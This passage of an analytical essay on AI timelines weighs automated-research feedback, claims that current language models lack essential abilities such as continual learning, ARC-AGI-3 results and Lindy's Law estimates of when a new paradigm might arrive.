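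The speedrun is some evidence that labour is the scarcer input. The two contestants METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". But a run in that contest takes less than two minutes, whereas researchers may have to spend millions of dollars on training to tell whether a change helps a frontier model.

The objection is stronger if the largest algorithmic gains appear only at large scale, as the comparison of LSTMs and Transformers suggested. Automated researchers limited to small experiments might try the right idea, see almost no benefit and discard it. Forethought cites a projection that algorithms became about 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew, but would have become only 155 times more efficient if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. At that fixed scale, efficiency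 would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. Almost all of that slower progress came from the Transformer, so without another advance that large, progress at fixed compute could be even slower.

Forethought argues that scale-dependent gains could also make rapid progress more likely. Each increase in compute may bring a new set of useful algorithms within reach, and the number found at earlier scales is weak evidence of how many there will be at the next. If AI took over research when training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP, it might find many improvements that nobody could have noticed at 10^27. Large experiments also make good ideas easier to recognise. With today's compute, even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM, so researchers would need less taste to see its value.

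The compute objection is therefore a stronger argument against explosive progress on a fixed stock of chips than against fast automated research while companies are still building data centres.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Timelines could be short even if AI sped up research only once. Doubling the pace of research would halve the wait for a missing invention, if the speed-up applied to the kind of research that produces inventions. But the shortest timelines usually assume that each improvement in AI speeds up the next.

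Cunningham and colleagues work out what this would take. They define *self-sustaining acceleration* as progress that speeds up even when the number of people and chips stays the same. It requires that

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The return to research, for example, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Suppose 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 0.8% more efficient, 1% more efficiency adds 0.5% to capability, and 1% more capability adds 2% to research effort. The product is 0.8, so growth gradually slows unless somebody adds people or chips. Fully automating research does not by itself guarantee a product above one.

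Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each extra point on Epoch's capabilities index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, and they think the figure has been rising. At 14 points a year, research productivity would grow about sevenfold a year with 15% a point, and a little over threefold with 9%. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine authors call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft", and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

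Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, draws on the same economic model but is much more doubtful. He estimates that the feedback would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which implies a gain of only 1.5% to 3% a point against a threshold of 15%. He still expects AI to improve very fast compared with other technologies, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

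Much of the gap between 9% and Naam's figure may come from whether one counts the help that engineers report or the pace of research as a whole. Between the release of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, around May 2025 and August 2026, the index would have risen about 17 points at Epoch's rate. A gain of 9% a point would compound to slightly more than fourfold, close to what Anthropic's staff reported. If the company's research as a whole became less than twice as fast over those months, the gain was at most about 4% a point, which is nearer to Naam's range. At that rate, the feedback would have to be almost four times stronger. This comparison is only a rough guide because it uses one company's statements and treats faster research as equivalent to more research effort.

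The feedback could also pass the threshold for a time and then weaken. Suppose training a model involves two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that step a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls by just under half, and further progress depends on the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, because AI will probably help more with work that is easy to check, such as making a trained model run faster, than with designing new kinds of network.

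The speed of progress also depends on how long each round of the feedback loop takes. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), capabilities can head towards infinity at a finite date only if the time per round rapidly approaches zero, though growth can still be faster than exponential without that. The AI Futures forecasters had left out the time needed to train a new model with each set of better algorithms. When they added it in 2026, they forecast somewhat slower progress after automation.

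Faster AI research might not transform society straight away either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. AI could become superhuman at optimising code while lacking the data to learn most other jobs, and algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate much more than the economy. But revenue could strengthen the feedback where better algorithms alone are too weak, because a company that earns more from its models can buy more chips. That route is slower because the chips and data centres have to be built.

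## The case that current methods lack something essential

Many AI researchers think that no affordable amount of computing power will turn today's systems into transformative AI, because the systems lack some ability that people have. They disagree about which ability it is, but their arguments share a form:

1. Transformative AI requires ability X.
2. Current methods do not produce X at any scale developers can afford.
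3. No modest addition to those methods would produce it.

"Current methods" here means language models with the additions developers have already made, such as training on checkable tasks.

Pointing out that humans have an ability, as people often do, doesn't show that AI needs it, because an AI might get the same results in another way. Which abilities an AI needs also depends on the goal. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, includes the physical skill of athletes in his definition of AGI, but an AI could transform science without it.

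A claim about scale needs evidence from models of different sizes. The clearest such evidence comes from ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles from 2019. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that language models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, after years of growth in compute.

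The same puzzles show that it is risky to claim no modest addition to current methods will help. Models began to solve them once OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. Someone who said in 2023 that scale alone would not produce this ability was right, but would have been wrong within two years if they had concluded that language models would never have it.

### Adapting to unfamiliar problems

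François Chollet, who designed ARC-AGI-1, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate work only in fields where they have plenty of knowledge and a program can check exactly whether an answer is right. People can reason about things they know little about. If the paper is right, companies will have to collect data and build checking programs for each new field, and models will do badly at anything nobody has prepared them for.

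The paper also introduces a harder test, likewise called ARC-AGI-3, which consists of 135 small games on a grid of coloured squares. Nobody tells the player what the rules are or how to win. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them finished. The score for a level is

(actions a person needed ÷ actions the AI needed)²

so an AI that takes ten times as many actions as a person would score 1%.

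When the test came out in March 2026, the best score was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The score was so low because the model failed to finish most levels, not just because the formula penalizes slow solutions harshly. The testers stop a model once it has used five times as many actions as a person, so any level it finishes scores at least about 4%. An average of 0.5% therefore means that Opus 4.6 finished at most about an eighth of the levels, with later levels weighted more heavily, as they are in the test.

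*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey from the same month, concluded that even systems that do well on static puzzles lack the ability to learn on their own, which is central to human intelligence. Chollet said any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

Scores rose within six months. A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it can remember. With the standard harness, which is the same for every model, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. Astra scored 99.9% with another harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared that 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but that only the 62.7% is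 a fair comparison.

Before the launch, the test's designers wrongly expected AI to need many more actions than people even once it could finish the games. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called the result "a meaningful step change" in a statement for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

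ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Training may also explain part of the result. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the reasoning behind the solutions, and repeat this millions of times. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this may have happened with the earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3 used the right number for each colour in its reasoning, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour.

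To make this harder, the designers kept 110 of the 135 games private and made them unlike the public ones. That rules out memorising the private games, but not training on thousands of other games of the same general kind. OpenAI has published little about how it built Astra, so outsiders can't tell how much such training contributed, or whether the methods of March 2026 were enough. The result does show that developers needed less than six months to get past a limit that looked severe.

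### Continuing to learn after training

Some of the early failures on ARC-AGI-3 came from how the models were run rather than from a lack of intelligence. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) examines why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. After every move, the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning, leaving only a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

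OpenAI stands to gain from this explanation, and ARC Prize defends its standard setup as the fairest way to compare companies' models. But the experiment shows that an apparent inability to learn can be partly due to a lack of memory, which is much easier to fix.

A person who has done a job for six months is usually much better at it than when they started. A language model can read notes from earlier work, but its parameters stay the same, so it does not otherwise improve until its developers train it again. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Hassabis said that giving a model a user's data to read was only a first step. He wanted a method that changes the model itself over time, and said that nobody had found one yet. DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned continually from its own games, but he was unsure whether its techniques would work in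 the messier real world.

Steven Byrnes goes much further in *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects future AI to learn any job the way people do, through practice, but he thinks language models never will, whatever developers add to them. A person can get much better at operating a new kind of remote-controlled robot within a few hours, for example, without anyone redesigning their brain first. Byrnes also thinks language models will never start a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help.

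He cites the brain as evidence that a better learning method exists. The human cortex has about 100 million repeating units with much the same structure, and he thinks they all run roughly the same learning algorithm. The genome would fit in less than a gigabyte, which is far too small to contain much knowledge, so people must learn nearly everything they know. People with the same brain design that evolved on the African savannah also invented farming, computers and rockets. He concludes that there is a powerful learning algorithm nobody has yet discovered, and guesses that it could train a human-level AI on a single gaming graphics card.

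This is a good argument that better methods than today's are possible, but a much weaker one that today's methods will fail, since a clumsy method can still reach the goal if its developers can afford it. Byrnes says he is not arguing for that part of his view in the essay and expects we will find out fairly soon.

The best reply is that developers may not need to copy the way people learn. They can give models longer memories, let them keep organised notes, and retrain them every few months. Kokotajlo's idea of pooling the experience of every copy would provide more data for the retraining. It is uncertain whether these methods would be enough for a year-long project, because notes leave out much of what a person learns from experience. Of the proposed missing abilities, learning from experience as people do is the one that sceptics and developers most agree current systems lack, though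 they disagree about how hard it will be to add.

### Learning from little data

Language models also need much more data than people do. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens of text, while a child hears fewer than about 100 million words by the age of 13. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 debate with fellow AI safety researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen treats this as a sign that the models lack some of the algorithms behind human intelligence. Demski gave roughly even odds at the time that AI would be rapidly improving itself by 2029.

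Demski had changed his mind about data because of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on about as much text as a child encounters. Contestants roughly matched GPT-2 by changing the network and training repeatedly on the same text. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed, since GPT-2 is far worse with language than a teenager. The contest shows that the amount of data a model needs can be reduced, but nobody has shown that the same methods would make a leading model as data-efficient as a person.

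Astra needed very little experience of each new game, but only after an enormous amount of training. For most jobs, what a model can learn after training probably matters more than how much training it needed, because a company can pay for the training once but cannot collect a million examples of every problem its customers have. ARC-AGI-3 is the best evidence so far that models can learn from little data after training, at least in small, closed worlds.

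### Forming new concepts

Benson-Tilsen mainly argues that a strong mind must be able to form its own concepts, including ones nobody has had before, and that this takes several algorithmic ideas nobody has found yet. A child works out largely independently what a chair is, then learns that other people call it "chair", whereas language models mostly pick up concepts that people have already formed and written about.

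He does not expect models to learn this ability from text, because people rarely write down how they reach an idea. A published proof leaves out the false starts, the half-formed analogies and the small judgements about what to try next. Even mathematicians who have tried to describe their own thinking could record only a little of it.

Demski replies that developers have already moved beyond copying text. A model that only predicts text can at best do what people have written a lot about. Training from human feedback raises that limit to what people can recognise as good. Training on checkable tasks raises it further, because the model can learn ways of thinking that nobody wrote down. He also cites an experiment in which a model trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write out the function's code. Benson-Tilsen answers that the model was only attaching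 a name to ideas it already had.

Mathematics is a good place to check whether models are gaining what critics say they lack. In 2025 Demski found that models could explain category theory well but made basic mistakes on slightly unusual questions. When he asked for new proofs, they often assumed what they were supposed to prove, and newer versions still did this in ways that were harder to spot. By July 2026, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that had been open since the 1970s. In September it reported that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, and said in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems.

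In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many included proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, so mathematicians still have to check them. A Lean proof is stronger evidence, but someone must still confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript.

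The checked results alone are strong evidence that language models can solve more than textbook problems. They are weaker evidence that models can come up with new concepts, because a model can prove a conjecture using ideas that mathematicians already have. Hassabis made this distinction in January 2026, when he told Kantrowitz that coming up with a breakthrough conjecture is much harder than solving one. Some people doubt the distinction is so sharp. They think new concepts mostly come from combining old ones, which models can do, and that models mainly need to get better at noticing which combinations are useful.

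According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which developers would train a model only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Sceptics would find a pass very hard to explain away. A failure would be weaker evidence, because far less text survives from before 1911 than developers now use, so the model might have failed for lack of data.

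### Understanding the physical world

Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research for many years, argues that text leaves out most of what people know about the world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes of data through the eyes, roughly as much as the text used to train the largest language models. A toddler who has never read anything knows that an unsupported cup will fall. LeCun wants systems that learn from video to predict future objects and events rather than individual pixels, and that use those predictions to plan. In September 2026 the French outlet Alliancy reported that he still did not consider language models a viable route to human-level intelligence.

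Robotics gives his argument some support. Hassabis said in January that AI was still far from matching people's physical abilities. But Hassabis rejects the view that language models are a dead end. He is sure that large foundation models, a class that includes language models, will be a key component of AGI, and is unsure only whether they will be the whole of it.

Models have not struggled for long with written tests of physical common sense. Demski mentions HellaSwag, a test of how everyday situations are likely to continue. He thinks models were slow to master it, but later ones got nearly everything right. These results do not show that the models could control a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen, but even a model without that ability might help engineers design more capable robots.

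### Reliability

Gary Marcus doubts models' reliability more than their ability to do impressive things. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the robustness of Astra's new abilities the key question, and expects the model to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. At the end of 2024, he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on ten difficult tasks. As far as Marcus knew in September 2026, no AI had done any of them.

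Marcus was pleased with one aspect of Astra, the compact notes it wrote itself in a kind of algebra while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games. The notes recorded where objects were, what the rules were and what to do next. He has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he took the notes as a vindication. If he is right that such models were missing, Astra's use of them counts against the claim that developers could not add what is missing to systems like today's. OpenAI describes Astra as the product of pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work, which sounds more like an extension of earlier methods than a replacement.

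Other tests of Astra support his worry about reliability. TNW reports that its rate of hallucination, or making things up, on one independent knowledge test was 51%, down from its predecessor's 92% but still very high. Astra also did worse than its predecessor on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts.

Reliability fits the common form of the argument less well than the other candidates do, because models already have some of it and METR's 80% time horizons show that it has been increasing. The stronger evidence for Marcus is that OpenAI's agents still fail a fair number of short research tasks, which limits how much they can do without people checking their work.

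### Two ways to read the results

On one reading of this record, developers keep getting past the limits that sceptics name. ARC-AGI-1 remained unsolved for about five years, while ARC-AGI-3 went from almost entirely unsolved to mostly solved in less than six months. On this view, most of the specific abilities that people say are missing are ones nobody has worked on yet.

An attendee at one of Demski and Benson-Tilsen's discussions compared this to whack-a-mole, because even if researchers can fix every shortcoming someone names, there will be others that nobody has thought of. Demski replied that researchers can find them one at a time, because when an attempt to build a more capable model fails, they can try again. He also thought AI might not need every human ability to take over much of the work of fixing its remaining shortcomings.

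The other reading is that the tests share a format that suits these models. In a typical test, the problem stays the same while the model works on it, success is clearly defined, and a program can check the result, so developers can produce huge numbers of similar problems for training. ARC-AGI-3 removed the instructions but kept these features. When Kirgis and colleagues gave agents open-ended research questions without an automatic score, the agents did the engineering well but the research badly.

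Benson-Tilsen adds that when a result impresses people, they conclude that the model is more capable than they thought, but often forget to conclude that the task needed less general intelligence than they thought. Demski agreed that fluent conversation had turned out to need less understanding than he once expected. However, a sceptic could use this argument to dismiss any result, so it is only fair if the sceptic also names a task that they would accept as evidence.

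How much a high score on ARC-AGI-3 should change someone's mind depends on which of these readings they accept. Suppose someone began 2026 thinking there was a 50% chance that models lacked an essential ability to adapt. If they thought a score above 50% by September had a 5% chance of happening if the ability was missing and a 30% chance if it was not, the result should lower their probability that it is missing from 50% to 14%. If they instead gave that score a 20% chance even with the ability missing, because training on similar games might produce it anyway, their probability should fall only to 40%.

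Sceptics who had expected the test to stay difficult for years should probably change their views by close to the larger amount. Chollet had said beforehand that a rapid rise in scores would be meaningful. But the result bears mainly on whether models can adapt to unfamiliar problems of a closed kind. It hardly affects the case that models need to learn continually over months, since a person finishes the games in minutes, and it is weak evidence about whether models can form new scientific concepts.

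### What researchers and forecasters expect

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published the best-known survey on this question in March 2025, as part of a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Asked whether "scaling up" current AI approaches was likely to produce AGI, 76% of the 475 respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely", according to Landymore in *Tip the Scales*. Van der Weij notes in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* that about two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies.

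The question's wording makes the result less decisive than it sounds. Respondents could reasonably answer "unlikely" whether they thought AGI needed one modest addition, such as a better memory, or thought the whole approach was hopeless. The survey therefore supports the claim that scale alone is not enough, but doesn't show how many researchers think language models are a dead end. Respondents also answered when reasoning models were at most a few months old. Later progress has not proved the majority wrong, because developers did not rely on scale alone.

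The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* says the report's list of weaknesses included long-term planning, continual learning, memory of particular events, causal reasoning and an understanding of physical reality. Models have clearly improved at planning and causal reasoning, as ARC-AGI-3 shows, but they still do not learn continually.

In a more recent survey, conducted in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts about dates instead of methods. It asked when AI would outperform a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. If it does happen by then, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would give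 only about a 40% chance by 2050.

These dates are much later than most people who run AI companies predict, but they do not show how many of the experts think an essential ability is missing. Excelling in every such occupation is a demanding target, and some experts may have doubted that compute would keep growing. The survey also predates Astra. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

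Someone can think current methods lack important abilities and still have short timelines, as Hassabis does. In 2026 he repeatedly named continual learning, memory, long-term planning and consistency as unsolved problems. In The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he describes current systems as "jagged intelligences" that can fail at elementary things when someone rephrases a question. Yet in October he said AGI was two to three years away, which Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) gives as 2028 or 2029.

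His forecasts have not moved steadily in one direction:

| When he spoke | What he said about AGI | Approximate years |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Three to five years away | 2028 to 2030 |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years away | 2031 to 2036 |
| April 2026 | "Very good chance" within five years | By 2031 |
| May 2026 | About 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years away | 2028 or 2029 |

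In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), Marcus compares the forecasts from January and May 2026 and sides with the earlier one, adding that AGI will not arrive this decade. The October forecast is close to the one Hassabis gave Kantrowitz in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (2025), when he already listed planning, long-term memory and inventing scientific hypotheses among the missing abilities. Hassabis runs a company that sells AI, and Tom's Guide reports that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments take AI more seriously, so his dates deserve some caution. But he and Marcus use the same definition of AGI, agree on much of what current systems cannot do, and differ mainly over how long it will take to add those abilities.

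## If a new paradigm is needed, are timelines long?

A sceptic who argues that transformative AI is far off because current methods are not enough has to assume that researchers will take a long time to find the missing method and make it work. People often leave that assumption unstated.

The time needed to find a new paradigm probably depends on how much has to change. A paradigm is a family of methods that share a basic design, and it can be narrow or broad. LeCun would replace language models but keep deep learning, while Marcus would combine deep learning with something else.

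### Known methods, or better ones

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is an imagined conversation in which he attacks Cotra's forecast. He argues that if AGI arrives as early as 2025, its makers may use a route that some researchers already know, which would mean Cotra was wrong about how much compute it takes. If it arrives in 2040, he argues, they will use a better route that nobody knew in 2021, so a calculation based on 2021's methods is of little use for predicting the date.

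Yudkowsky thought deep learning would stay the leading method until the end only if the end came soon, because researchers keep looking for cheaper ways to reach the next milestone. He gives 2030 as the limit in one place and 2040, followed by three question marks, in another. In Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), a transcript of a discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he adds that designs are likely to be replaced if they are hard to scale, plausibly before anyone can scale them to general intelligence.

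Yudkowsky gives the example of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. In 2007 the leading entry averaged the results of 107 models. A modern engineer would train one larger model, but at the time nobody had a standard way to turn much more compute into much better results. Deep learning provided one a few years later. Yudkowsky also points out that if better algorithms had only reduced the compute needed, at the rate Cotra assumed, researchers could have matched any AI system of 2021 with the methods of 2006 and about fifty times the compute. He thinks they plainly could not have.

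Yudkowsky is certain that another such change is possible but much less sure when it will come. The imagined Open Philanthropy objects that a forecast based on a known method sets a latest date only if the method works, and asks how he can doubt that it works and still say the forecast is too late. He admits that the objection is partly fair and says he has separate reasons for believing in shorter timelines.

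The weak point of the either-or argument is that it covers only the cases in which known methods work or someone soon finds better ones. Many sceptics expect a third case, in which known methods fail and nobody finds a replacement for decades. Ruling that out requires an estimate of how long a replacement would take.

### Alexander's estimate

Scott Alexander offers such an estimate in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He lists the main discoveries behind today's language models and asks which of them researchers would have to replace to reach AGI. If they have to replace the Transformer, the field needs another advance of that size, and the last one came nine years ago. If they have to replace deep learning, the last comparable advance came about sixteen years ago, since he dates modern deep learning to 2010.

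He then applies a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law, by which the longer something has lasted, the longer one should expect it to continue. He gives only the results, but they follow from a simple formula. If a state of affairs has lasted t years, then

chance that it ends within s more years = s / (t + s)

The formula assumes that we are looking at a random moment in the life of the present state, so the fraction of its life that has passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The state ends within s more years if that fraction is at least t/(t + s), which has probability 1 − t/(t + s), or s/(t + s).

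| Size of the advance | Years since the last one | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within | Chance by 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years | 40% |
| Deep learning | 16 | about 5 years | 16 years | 48 years | 27% |

Alexander stresses the 25% column. He says that even people who think AI needs a new paradigm should give it a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years, which is about as long as believers in language models expect AGI to take. But many of those believers think the chance of AGI in that time is closer to 50%, so the two forecasts are not equivalent. The same rule also gives a 25% chance that an advance the size of the Transformer takes more than 27 years. His figures are a good reply to someone who dismisses the possibility of AGI in the next decade, but they are also compatible with long timelines.

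### How far to trust the rule

The rule is weak evidence because it uses only the time since the last advance. Its result also depends on which advance one counts. If AI needs only another step like the reasoning models of 2024, t is two years and the rule gives a 25% chance of getting one within eight months.

Alexander's own list has nothing between the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network that he dates to 1967, and modern deep learning in 2010. Someone applying the rule in 1976, nine years after the perceptron, would have found a 50% chance of a comparable advance by 1985. The wait from 1976 was 34 years. Under the rule, a wait that long had a 21% chance, so the gap does not refute it, but it shows how little a forecaster learns from the rule.

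Researchers usually make the easier discoveries first, so the next advance may be harder. Alexander replies that fields also gain researchers, and that the two effects tend to cancel out. The number of AI researchers has grown extraordinarily fast, and AI itself may soon add to it, so he treats the rule as an upper limit on the wait. That seems too strong, because many of the new researchers work on improving language models, and extra people help less if few of them are looking for a replacement.

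AI may need more than one further advance. Suppose it needs two, each the size of the Transformer, and researchers look for both at the same time. If the searches are independent, the chance of having both by 2032 is 40% × 40%, or 16%. If the second search can begin only after the first succeeds, the rule doesn't help, because at t = 0 it gives a 100% chance of another advance immediately.

Laboratories then have to adopt the method and scale it up. Five years passed between the Transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander thinks developers spent most of that time building up to large training runs, and that they could now use a new method at that scale quickly. If scaling took two years, the advance would have to arrive by 2030 to matter by 2032, which has a 31% chance. If scaling took five years, the advance would have to arrive by 2027, which has a 10% chance. The date therefore depends about as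 much on the speed of adoption as on the speed of discovery.

Alexander's second argument does not depend on the rule. He thinks laboratories will not risk much on new paradigms while language models keep improving with scale. If that improvement stops, he expects them to spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already have, after which progress will resume from where it stopped. On this view, extending the trend in language models gives roughly the right date even if the final system is not a language model.

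This argument is in tension with the first one. If laboratories hardly look for alternatives until scaling fails, the years since 2017 were not years of full effort, and they are weaker evidence of how long a serious search would take. The argument also assumes that a workable proposal already exists. That may be true, but the researchers who averaged 107 models in 2007 would gladly have adopted a better way to use compute.

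Readers of Astral Codex Ten disagreed about how hard laboratories are now searching for a new paradigm. One thought that companies in a race must already be working hard on every available approach. Another gave a commercial reason for holding back on models that keep learning after release. Companies now replace their leading models every few months, so a customer's copy would have to start learning again each time. If that is the main obstacle, it would shrink once companies released new models less often.

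### What the answer does to a forecast

Suppose a forecaster in 2026 gives a 50% chance that current methods are enough, and a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2032 if they are. If they are not, the forecaster gives a 40% chance that a major advance arrives by 2032, as in Alexander's calculation for the Transformer, and a 50% chance that such an advance is both sufficient and scaled up in time. The total is

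0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% × 50% = 35% + 10% = 45%

The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Total with a lower value | Total with a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods are enough | 50% | 30% (at 20%) | 60% (at 80%) |
| Transformative AI by 2032 if they are | 70% | 30% (at 40%) | 55% (at 90%) |
| An advance arrives by 2032 if they are not | 40% | 40% (at 20%) | 50% (at 60%) |
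| The advance is enough and scaled in time | 50% | 39% (at 20%) | 51% (at 80%) |

Whether current methods are enough still matters a great deal. Someone who is sure they are gives a 70% probability within six years, and someone who is sure they are not gives 20%. A sceptic about language models should therefore have longer timelines than a believer, other things equal, but 20% is far from remote. To get below 5%, the sceptic would need to cut both of the last two inputs to about 20%, and doubts about language models alone do not justify either cut.

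The sceptic's figure also rises slowly. The rule gives a 53% chance of an advance the size of the Transformer by 2036. If half of such advances are enough to produce transformative AI in time, the chance of transformative AI is about 26%. That chance can never pass 50% unless researchers try again after an advance that falls short.

The inputs also depend on each other. Language models that fall short of transforming society might still be good enough at research to help find the next method sooner. If they stall badly, companies may lose the money they would need to develop another method.

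### Seven routes to 2035

*Pathways to short TAI timelines*, Zershaaneh Qureshi's report for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, reaches a similar conclusion without numbers. It describes seven scenarios in which transformative AI arrives by 2035. The scenarios differ in whether compute scaling runs into a serious obstacle and in what happens next.

| Scenario | What drives progress | Do current methods have to be enough? |
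|---|---|---|
| Straight Path | Scaling continues, with quick fixes for problems such as data | Yes |
| Rising Tide | Scaling meets an obstacle, but revenue from AI pays for a way past it | Mostly, if the obstacle is money or chips |
| New Spark | Scaling stalls, then AI research by AI keeps progress at its present rate | Only to automate research |
| New Engine | Scaling stalls, then AI research by AI makes progress much faster | Only to automate research |
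| Dual Engine | Scaling continues and AI also speeds up research | Yes |
| Two further scenarios | A new approach to AI leads to a transformative system fairly quickly | No |

The last column is an interpretation, since Qureshi sorts the scenarios by obstacles and feedback. In New Spark, AI systems must also be fairly close to transformative when they take over research, because they only maintain its existing pace. In New Engine, they can be further from transformative at that point.

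Qureshi argues that having so many plausible routes to transformative AI should strengthen belief in short timelines. A reader asked whether seven "plausibles" add up to a "likely". They might, depending on how probable each scenario is. If the seven exclude one another and each has a 3% chance, the total is 21%, and at 10% each it is 70%. Splitting one scenario into two also raises the count without making transformative AI more likely. Qureshi agreed that numbers would help. She had tried to build a model, but small changes in its inputs changed the results wildly.

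The list is more useful for testing sceptics' arguments. Someone who shows that language models lack an essential ability has ruled out Straight Path and Dual Engine, and perhaps Rising Tide, but still needs separate objections to the other four.

### A method that arrives suddenly

Steven Byrnes expects a new method to need neither years of development nor enormous training runs, although most of this discussion assumes it would need both, as language models did. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that once a brain-like method does anything impressive enough for people to see it as a route to AGI, it would take another 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence. That research might take two years, or almost no time. He contrasts this with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which the same progress takes millions of person-years.

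Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but, Byrnes thinks, limits how far they can go. He argues that a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, and mentions deaf children in Nicaragua who, without a grammatical language to copy, created one. For most of its development, such a system would be worse than language models at everything it could do, so few people would pay attention to it. By the time it understood the world as well as a person does, the hard part would already be done, and going far beyond that level would take little extra work, much as it took little for AlphaZero to go far beyond the level of a skilled player.

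Byrnes accepts that profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that were possible years earlier. But he argues that such leaps do happen, as with wheels on suitcases, and that some simple ideas take a long time to find.

A commenter gave several reasons to expect a slower arrival:

- Researchers would build weak versions of the method before strong ones, and could combine them with language models or with imitation of human data. Both would produce useful systems earlier and make the change more gradual.
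- One could explain the core of a modern language model in about thirty pages, yet it took many years of work to get from that core to today's systems.
- In Go, the commenter estimates, going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times more compute.
- Long before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, someone with a data centre could train a less efficient version that automates much of AI research.

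Byrnes answers that a gradual change requires some bottleneck that lets the method do impressive things but keeps it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he cannot think of one. The commenter suggests efficiency, since the first working version might need a thousand times more compute than a human brain uses in a lifetime, and researchers would take a while to close that gap. This seems more likely because first versions of complicated methods are usually inefficient, though nobody can check it against a method that does not exist.

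Even if Byrnes is right, transformative AI could arrive suddenly but still be many years away. In 2025 he wrote that the new paradigm was "probably 5 to 25 years" away and stressed that nobody knows. Spreading the probability evenly over 2030 to 2050 would put only 10% by 2032 and 30% by 2036. His view removes most of the delay for scaling up after the discovery, but gives no reason to expect the discovery sooner. It also means forecasters would have almost no trend to extend and might get very little warning.

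### Reasons to expect a slow change

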